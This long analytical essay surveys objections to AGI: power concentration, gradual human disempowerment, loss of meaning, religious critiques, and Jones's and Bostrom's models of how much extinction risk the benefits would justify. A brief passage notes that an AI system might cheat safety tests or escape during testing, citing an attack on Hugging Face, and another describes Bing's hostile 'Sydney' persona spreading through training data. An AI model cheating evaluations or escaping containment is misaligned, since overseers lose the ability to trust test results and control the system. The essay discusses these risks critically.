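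*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. It argues that people who don't control AGI would lose all leverage over those who do, and would have to rely on their kindness. Workers can't usefully strike if nobody wants their labour, and rebels can't hope that a robot army will hesitate to shoot. Votes might not protect people without AGI either, because a defeated government leaves office only if it chooses to or if armed people force it out.

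Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, are a partial precedent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. Norway, however, has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. It had competitive elections and a capable civil service long before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a government's financial independence if they come first. But Norway is a mild test, because its government still needs Norwegians to staff the army and the courts.

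This objection is mainly about who commands AGI. A thousand owners who could check one another would be much less dangerous than one. Competition law could help keep ownership spread out, and a constitution could require several branches of government to approve any use of military AI. Developers could also train the AI in armies and police forces to refuse illegal orders, but whoever decided which orders it refuses would hold a form of power too. People would need to win these protections while governments still depend on their citizens.

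Giving everyone shares in AI companies would help with income but might not preserve people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Is deploying AGI an act of aggression?

Another post from 2023, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, bases a moral objection on this imbalance. It compares AGI developers to a stranger who drags a short-sighted person into an alley, drugs them and corrects their eyesight with a laser. Even if the operation succeeds, the stranger has taken away the patient's choice.

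On this view, an aligned AGI would spread its creator's values exactly. A country that had it might also gain a robot army and a shield against nuclear missiles. Others who would hate the resulting world, some of them with nuclear weapons, might fight to prevent it. The author imagines someone about to press the button that launches such an AGI, while each of the world's eight billion people in turn gets a gun and a chance to shoot that person. The author guesses that the person would be dead within the first hundred turns.

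One commenter replied that the same argument would condemn industrialisation. The commenter valued a liberal society in which people may build and sell technologies as long as they obey the law, and thought technological progress had greatly improved human life. The commenter also argued that if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, someone else could sell one that did what the customer wanted, and customers would buy that. The post's author answered that earlier inventions left power with groups of people, who have to negotiate with each other and whose armies can mutiny, whereas an army of aligned AGIs couldn't mutiny.

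The commenter seems right about ordinary displacement. A translator who loses her clients to a cheaper program suffers a real loss, but nobody has attacked her, and she has no right to stop her clients from switching. She can still vote, retrain and claim benefits. The charge of aggression becomes much more plausible if AGI would also remove those protections, or let one country dictate to all the others. That depends largely on how suddenly one developer could pull ahead, which is also what the commenter thought most of the disagreement was about.

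So the argument is strongest against deploying AGI unilaterally, and an international agreement to share AGI's benefits and limit its military use would address much of it. Whether anyone may impose a risk of catastrophe on people who haven't consented is a separate question.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about a process that can happen without a dictator or a hostile machine. They argue that societies serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Societies also depend on people's labour and thinking, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AGI could remove it from the economy, culture and the state.

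In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff, or waits for human approval, loses business to one that doesn't. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which makes people even less competitive. Less money then goes to workers, and more goes to the owners of AI or to AI systems that make spending decisions themselves.

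People might become richer throughout this process and still lose influence. Suppose that human households account for 90% of an economy's spending and AI-run businesses account for the rest. If household spending grows by 3% a year and AI-run businesses' spending grows by 20%, households will spend 2.4 times as much after 30 years, but their share will have fallen to about 8%. Most of the economy would then be producing for buyers other than households. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

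Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs need human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI can create ideas and pass them on without human hosts. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. An ideology that spread this way could keep spreading however much it hurt people.

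Finally, governments would collect their taxes from AI companies and rely on machines for security. Politicians would ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Citizens would still vote, but the laws might be too complicated for them to follow without an AI, and governments would have little reason to fear protests if they could predict them all.

When one institution tries to repair the others, it can make things worse. If a government pays everyone a basic income because wages have collapsed, people are better off, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

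A similar process may occur in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects values the people would not have expressed on their own. If those teams outcompete people working without AI, more and more important work will drift away from human values, even though people took part in it.

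Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this picture leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people would notice what was happening and organise. He expects the future to branch or reverse, and thinks conflict over AGI's expected arrival might be more disruptive than the gradual decline.

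He is right that people rarely give up power quietly. Kulveit and colleagues use tobacco companies as an example of money corrupting both politics and culture. Those companies delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes and banned advertising, and smoking fell. The reformers, though, had votes, independent courts and doctors whom the public trusted. With AGI, people might lose such advantages while they were still arguing about the problem. Governments could also focus on the wrong problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep rushing emergency relief to visibly collapsing industries while nobody addresses the slow loss of people's economic role. This is a scenario, not evidence, but governments have often neglected slow problems.

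If alignment were solved, people could ask their AGIs to warn them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest going further, with AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. That would help, but a warning isn't enough when everyone has a reason to carry on. Even if every fishing crew knows the fish are running out, a crew that stops alone loses money.

People can also depend on AI without being powerless, just as city dwellers depend completely on farmers without being ruled by them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A society could apply that test to each job it hands to AI by checking whether people could still overrule the AI or do without it.

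Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major decisions, taxing its revenues, limiting the assets it may own, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits mostly to buy time, because a country that accepted them might fall behind one that didn't, and they say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, personally estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result.

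Equal ownership would slow the process, since households would keep their spending power, but governments still wouldn't need human soldiers or officials. So the objection is partly to AGI itself, or at least to using it wherever it is cheaper than a person. Each step in the process is plausible, but it is much less certain that people couldn't reverse it.

### Work and meaning

Even if people kept their income and their political power, they might have nothing useful to do. Nick Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines a world where technology does everything better than humans. Losing paid work is the easier problem, because people could fill their time with leisure. But many leisure activities also have a practical purpose. There would be less reason to exercise if a pill kept everyone fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain, and robots might even be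 better parents than humans.

Bostrom thinks such lives could still be very good. People could enjoy far more pleasure and richer experiences, such as a deeper appreciation of beauty. They could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. And some purposes would survive because they require a particular person, such as going to a friend's wedding because she wants you there.

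Critics who value effort have the least to fear from a world with controlled AGI. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that achievements are valuable partly because they are difficult, and a mountain is just as hard to climb when a helicopter could take you to the top. Chess players have kept playing, and improving, in the decades since computers began to beat them.

Usefulness is harder to replace. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher worries that automation will break the link between what people do and the good that happens in the world. A former doctor may enjoy a game of medical puzzles as much as her old job, but playing it doesn't make any patients better. Some evidence suggests that people suffer when they lose a useful role. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed, and found that unemployed villagers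 read less and took less part in village life despite their free time. But the villagers were also poor and had expected to work. Many retired people, who have incomes and don't expect to work, seem to manage well.

Danaher also worries about opacity, a world that works well but nobody can understand. Mathematicians already face a mild version of this with computer-checked proofs that nobody can explain. A patient AGI might be an excellent teacher and could improve many people's understanding of the world, but it couldn't guarantee that human minds could grasp everything that mattered to them.

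These losses would occur however fairly a society shared out the wealth, so they count against AGI itself. But they seem fairly small compared with the illnesses it might cure. Few patients would refuse a treatment so that their doctor could feel useful. Societies could also reserve some work for people, such as judging criminal cases or teaching young children, where those affected may prefer a human even if a machine does the job better.

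### The Vatican's objection

The Catholic Church teaches that people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because of what they can do, so no machine can make them redundant. In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It treats human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, who has a body and a soul, lives in relationships with others, and seeks truth and ultimately God. A machine that could perform every intellectual task would still not have intelligence in this sense.

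The note discusses AGI directly and warns that some people who have lost touch with God may turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment. It says that putting a human creation in God's place is idolatry, and that people who do so end up worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. This objection would apply even to a perfectly safe AGI, perhaps more strongly, since people would be more tempted to worship a reliable AGI than a dangerous one.

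Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). He compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, whose builders tried to reach heaven by their own efforts. The Dialog's *Pope Leo's AI encyclical — Magnifica Humanitas — warns of dehumanization* (2026) reports that he aims the comparison at an AI future that excludes God. *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) asks people to accept human limitations "as a natural and positive reality".

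Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* quotes Leo as writing that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", since the people who design, fund, regulate and use it all leave their mark on it. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he also warns that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy. Governments and companies could reduce those dangers by spreading ownership and control. The objection to seeking salvation in a machine would remain, because it concerns the hope people place in AGI, and no institution could make that hope wise.

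People who don't believe in God have no reason to fear idolatry, but they can agree that dignity doesn't depend on usefulness, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI would make people worthless. The praise of limitations is harder to apply. The Church runs thousands of hospitals, so it doesn't want people to accept every limitation, and someone who hopes AGI will cure dementia may ask why ageing is different. A Catholic could reply that medicine cares for mortal people, whereas a project to abolish death denies that mortality is part of being human.

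### Is general intelligence bad for survival?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) goes further than these objections and questions whether intelligence itself is useful. He argues that general intelligence has no impressive record when measured by how long a form of life lasts. Cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs have nothing like general intelligence, yet cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years and horseshoe crabs for 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Larger brains may help individual animals to survive, as one study found in birds, but another found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

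Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive the mass extinction 66 million years ago, when an asteroid wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and burrow or live in water.

Klotz's main argument is what he calls the "existential risk paradox". Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks no other survival strategy in the history of life has produced threats to the species that uses it. In his view, general intelligence does so by its nature, because the knowledge needed to cure a disease can also be used to create one. Even a well-aligned AGI would have the same problem, and might reach the dangerous stage much faster.

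The comparison with horseshoe crabs is misleading because it sets one species, *Homo sapiens*, against a whole group, and none of the group's four living species is anywhere near 450 million years old. Klotz also acknowledges survivorship bias, since we notice the simple creatures that lasted. More than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of those lacked general intelligence. Cyanobacteria are an odd model of safety, because they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them. Some geologists think this also froze most of the planet.

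One species isn't enough evidence for a general law, especially when it hasn't died out. Humans have survived for 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, but they would have had about a 5% chance of doing so even if the annual risk of extinction had been 3.6%. Their survival is therefore consistent with anything from almost no risk to a very high one. Dinosaurs couldn't store food or deflect the asteroid, and Klotz accepts that an advanced intelligence might prevent such disasters. He calls this the most compelling objection to his view, but answers that humans have so far created dangers faster than they have learned to manage them.

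Klotz cautiously concludes that nobody has established the long-term survival value of general intelligence, and he is right. His suggestion that it may be negative is only a possibility. Neither point has much bearing on AGI, because humans already have general intelligence and nuclear weapons. The question now is whether AGI would add more danger than it removed, and the example of horseshoe crabs doesn't help answer it. If Klotz is right about the paradox, it is an objection to AGI itself, whoever owns it. The institutions that could answer that objection are those that keep dangerous knowledge from being turned into weapons, such as arms inspectorates and laboratory safety rules, and they would have to work much faster than they do today.

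Klotz raises the concern that an AGI might be conscious, and that its creators might then owe it something like what parents owe a child. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering. Nobody knows whether an AGI could suffer. If it could, keeping it perfectly obedient might be a serious wrong, even if every human benefited.

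## How much risk of catastrophe would the benefits justify?

People accept some risk of death for things they want. They drive to work and agree to operations, but few would drive if one trip in three were fatal. So people who oppose building AGI because it might kill everyone, or support it because they expect it to cure cancer, still need to say how large a risk the benefits would justify.

An economist and a philosopher have each built models to estimate how much risk of catastrophe the benefits would justify. Their estimates range from about 2% to 97%, mostly because of different assumptions about how much longer people would live.

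### The value of growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asked when a society should use an AI that could greatly speed up growth but might cause human extinction. In one version, the AI has a one-off chance of killing everyone, but otherwise raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Jones asked how high that chance could be before people were better off without the AI.

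The answer depends on how much people gain from extra consumption, meaning the goods and services they use. Jones measures how good a year of life is with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person and γ is risk aversion, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as c rises. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes the utility of being alive positive.

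To choose ū, Jones starts from what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death. A typical estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life has a utility of 6, so ū must be 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3.

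These constants largely explain the results. When γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so there is no upper limit to how good a year can be. When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year only 17% better than a year now. When γ = 3, the limit is 8%. With either of these higher values, people have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth.

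The cutoff comes from comparing the two futures. Jones assumes that people have a 1% chance of dying each year, and he discounts the future by a further 1% a year after allowing for births. When γ = 2, the total for each person alive today is

- 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325 without the AI, when consumption grows by 2% a year
- 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7 with the AI, when it grows by 10%.

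If δ is the chance of extinction, the AI is worth using when (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so δ must be below 4.9%. The same method gives the other cutoffs in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
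| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The published results differ slightly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, summarises them as an acceptable risk of 33% for log utility, 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% when γ is 3 and AI also halves mortality. The published model discounts people's own futures separately from the welfare of later generations, which probably explains the lower figure at γ = 2.

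With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes γ is above 1. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are unusually willing to take risks. If so, the people building AGI may accept a gamble that most of their customers would refuse.

### Why longer life matters so much

In Jones's model, halving the yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. It also raises the cutoff at γ = 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%.

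In the model, extra consumption adds less and less value, as a fourth television would, but extra years of life don't lose value this way. Death from AI and death from cancer are also equally bad for the person who dies, so a fall in one can directly make up for a rise in the other.

In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarises and extends Jones's work, Houlden (2024) explains simply where the 25% comes from. Someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year, and discounts their own future by 1% a year, can expect 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years of life. Halving the chance of death raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01) ≈ 66.7. Risking 50 years for 66.7 is worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 50/66.7 = 75%, so the risk can be as high as 25%, and this limit hardly depends on wealth.

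Many published estimates of the probability of catastrophe, such as Scott Alexander's 20%, are between 2% and 25%. On those estimates, a fairly risk-averse person should reject AGI if it would only make people rich, but accept it if it would also double their lifespan. Whether the risk is justified therefore depends heavily on whether AGI would bring such large medical benefits. Doubling the lifespan is close to the most optimistic of Amodei's hopes.

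Jones also considered what happens if society cares more about the distant future. The acceptable risk then falls towards zero if AI doesn't reduce mortality, because so much future welfare is at stake. But it rises above 90% if AI halves mortality, because longer lives make the population permanently larger. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, twice as many will be alive at any time. Someone who simply adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this.

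That calculation assumes that only AI would ever lengthen people's lives. If ordinary medicine could do the same a century later, AI would only bring the gain forward, and the acceptable risk would be very low again.

### Who would take the gamble?

In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is that consumption as a fraction of the American average. This comes to 6 years for someone at the average and 2.5 years for someone at half of it.

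In a simpler model by Jones, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs but carries some risk of extinction each year, and society chooses when to switch it off. Running it remains worthwhile until the value of a year of life reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 5 if the risk is 2%. The average American's value of a year of life is already above 5, so they would never switch the AI on. Someone with half the average consumption would run it for about five years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

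Houlden changed this model so that the economy would still grow by 2% a year without AI. This makes AI less attractive, because living standards would rise even without it. With nearly log utility and a 1% annual risk, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With greater risk aversion, never running it can become the best choice.

Houlden also modelled a six-month pause for safety work, which cut the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The AI would bring growth of 30% a year, so a pause would delay large gains. It was worthwhile only when risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and in August 2025 reported an error in that calculation. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in some additional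 cases.

All of this assumes that safety improves simply with time. A society could also pay for more safety research, and that may be worth a great deal of money even if the risk is worth taking. Jones (2025) points out that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than a year of GDP per person. He ran 10 million simulations in which the risk of extinction was between 0% and 2% and safety spending ranged from useless to very effective. On average, the best amount to spend was 8% of GDP, even if nobody cared about future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

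### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom is more interested in lifespan than in wealth. Some critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to surgery for severe heart disease. A patient who refuses the operation may live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she will gain many years. Similarly, everyone alive today will eventually die if nobody finds a way to prevent it.

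His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

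(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 97%.

More generally, let x be the chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe, m₀ and m₁ the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. A person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years of life without superintelligence and (1 − x)q₁/m₁ with it, so launching is better if x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

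The high limit comes mainly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x would have to be below 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

Refusing superintelligence, like refusing surgery, doesn't make people safe from death. But a surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died, and nobody has a record like that for superintelligence. Building it could also kill people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a surgical patient risks only her own life and can refuse.

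### When should people launch?

A patient might wait for a better surgeon, and humanity might wait for better alignment research. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p and falls at a rate λ. If people put off the launch for a very short time, dt, three things happen:

- They live for dt before the launch, so they gain dt years.
- The risk falls by λp·dt, which is worth λp·dt/m₁ years.
- A fraction m₀·dt of them die before the launch, and each loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years they could have expected from it.

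Waiting is therefore worthwhile if 1 + λp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁, which simplifies to

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

People should wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. Bostrom's appendix expresses the same answer as a launch date, t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the starting risk and r is the λ used here. The risk at that date is p₀e^(−rt*), which equals the threshold above.

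If the risk starts at 50%, and people don't discount the future, the results are as follows:

| λ | Launch once the risk is no higher than | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

Bostrom gives waits of 9.4 and 3.9 years for risks that fall by 10% and 50% a year. His second figure is shorter because a λ of 0.5 is a fall of only 39% a year. His table also gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, which seems to be a mistake, because his formula gives about 31.

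Waiting is pointless when safety research is very slow, because people die in the meantime and the launch doesn't become much safer. When research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are warranted when research moves at a speed between these extremes.

Even the best launch date can leave a large risk. With λ = 0.1, launching now would give people an expected 700 years of life. Launching after 9.5 years would give them about 900, despite a 19% chance that everyone dies. Waiting 39 years would reduce the risk to 1%, but more than 60% of the people alive today would be dead by then, and the expected years of life would fall to about 550.

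These waits are fairly short because the model counts the deaths of people now alive and ignores future generations. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) instead weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other risks to humanity that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and thought selfish actors should accept even higher risks.

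### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers work on weaker systems and have to guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Bostrom calls this Phase 1 and expects moderate progress. Once developers could launch AGI, researchers could test the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months (Phase 2a), fast progress for about another year (2b), and then several years at roughly the Phase 1 pace (2c). After that, progress would be very slow because the easier problems would already be solved (2d).

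He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before using it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If people can choose how fast to develop AGI, they should often speed up development to reach the more productive research sooner. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

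The rule for waiting shows why the pause is short. As the risk falls, it has to keep falling faster for further waiting to be worthwhile:

| Current risk | Share of that risk that another year must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 91% |

With each year of waiting, about 2.5% of today's people lose their chance of a much longer life. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by 5 percentage points, which easily makes up for that loss, but cutting a 5% risk by a tenth lowers it by only half a point, which does not. Research is also slowing down by the time the risk is that low, so the pause soon stops being worthwhile.

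Bostrom adds safety tests in another version. People start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so on average they expect 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, passing one test lowers the expected risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing one raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

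Both ideas depend on being able to study the system safely and trust the results. The attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test, gives us reason to doubt both. Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system can cheat. A system that can escape during testing also poses some of its danger before anyone has decided to launch it.

Bostrom considers that the world could become more dangerous once AGI is nearly ready, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. In his model, this makes the best pause shorter, since more people would die during each month of waiting. But if the danger came from the unlaunched AGI itself, launching it sooner would be an odd remedy, and it might be better to develop it more slowly.

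### Impatience and risk aversion

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model then falls from 97% to 44%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 15% at the same discount rate.

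Discounting also makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. People should launch immediately if they don't discount the future, but Bostrom finds that they should wait 29 years at a 3% discount rate. This is because the centuries they might gain count for less, while the risk of dying soon still counts almost in full.

But impatience can also favour an early launch. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, impatient people would want it sooner, and the best wait in this example would fall back to zero. Yet even if life became 10,000 times better, people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it, so waiting would still be worthwhile if the risk were large and falling quickly.

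Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about years of life. He uses a γ of 0.26, which isn't comparable with Jones's 2 or 3 because Jones's γ applies to risk aversion about consumption. Bostrom's adjustment raises the best wait in the same example from zero to 4.4 years, or from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the risk falls by 10% a year instead.

A coin flip shows what this γ means. Bostrom observes that few people would accept an even chance of dying now or doubling their remaining years. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept if the prize were more than about 2.6 times their remaining years. With 40 years left, such a person would take a 50% chance of immediate death for an equal chance of living another 102 years or more. Many people would probably refuse that too. The value of γ comes from health studies of ordinary lifespans, which may reveal little about how much anyone would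 want a ninth century of life.

Some people think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that, if it were right, it would be best to wait much longer. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which the future he imagines would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would still want to after 1,400 years.

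### The old and the young

The best launch date for humanity on average isn't the best for everyone. If the risk starts at 50% and λ is 0.1, the rule for waiting implies that an 80-year-old with eight years left should want to launch immediately, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years.

Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. So he concludes that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch earlier than his main results suggest. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

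This argument works only if poor and sick people get the treatment, and Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone gets the longer life. Suppose instead that each person has a one-in-ten chance of getting it and otherwise lives as they do now. In the simplest model, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to 7%.

### Outcomes worse than death

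In Bostrom's models, the worst outcome is death, which counts as zero years. Several readers objected that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in misery. To add this to the simplest model, suppose there is a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life worse than death, and x is still the chance that everyone dies.

- If each of those years is as bad as a normal year is good, x must be below 87%.
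- If each is ten times as bad, x must be below 42%.
- If each is 20 times as bad, launching isn't worthwhile even when x is zero.

Nobody knows whether 5% or any of these other numbers is right. One reader answered that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all the work better. That makes forced labour less likely, but cruel rulers don't always need an economic reason to enslave people.

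Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than his limits on the risk of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. This follows only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

### Longer lives without AGI

The models also depend on what medicine could achieve without AGI. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer.

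One reader complained that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because a breakthrough can change the results a lot. Suppose ordinary medicine and narrower AI soon raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200. In the simplest model, the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 86%. But with a starting risk of 50% and λ = 0.1, the best wait would rise from 9.5 years to 25, and people would launch at a risk of 4% instead of 19%.

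Bostrom replied to another reader that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile but has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as a further reason for any pause to come late. The value of such progress is also a reason to put more money into medical research now, whatever anyone thinks about AGI.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

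In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A reader used this to construct a parallel case in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, compared with the 40 years people can expect now. This is an improvement by the simplest model's measure, but almost everyone would call it monstrous. The reader argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

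Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not when the risk would be acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technological progress to continue. Finally, he pointed out that a lottery would give people equal chances but extremely unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

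His first answer is right about the simplest model, but the reader had a good reply, that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date leaves a 32% risk. By the same measure, killing 32% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be just as good. The distinction between killing and allowing progress doesn't help much either, since a company that launches a superintelligence is acting, and with a known chance of killing everyone.

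Jones acknowledges that his models have the same feature. They treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risk.

### What people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being when he should ask about their preferences. Haggstrom imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects that they wouldn't accept even 1%, and that most people would think the question was mad. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

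This is a guess about public opinion, and people might refuse because they don't believe anyone could live to 1,000. But they might also refuse because they want humanity to survive, or want to live in a world they understand. The calculation includes neither wish, and correcting beliefs about medicine wouldn't change the minds of people who refuse for these reasons.

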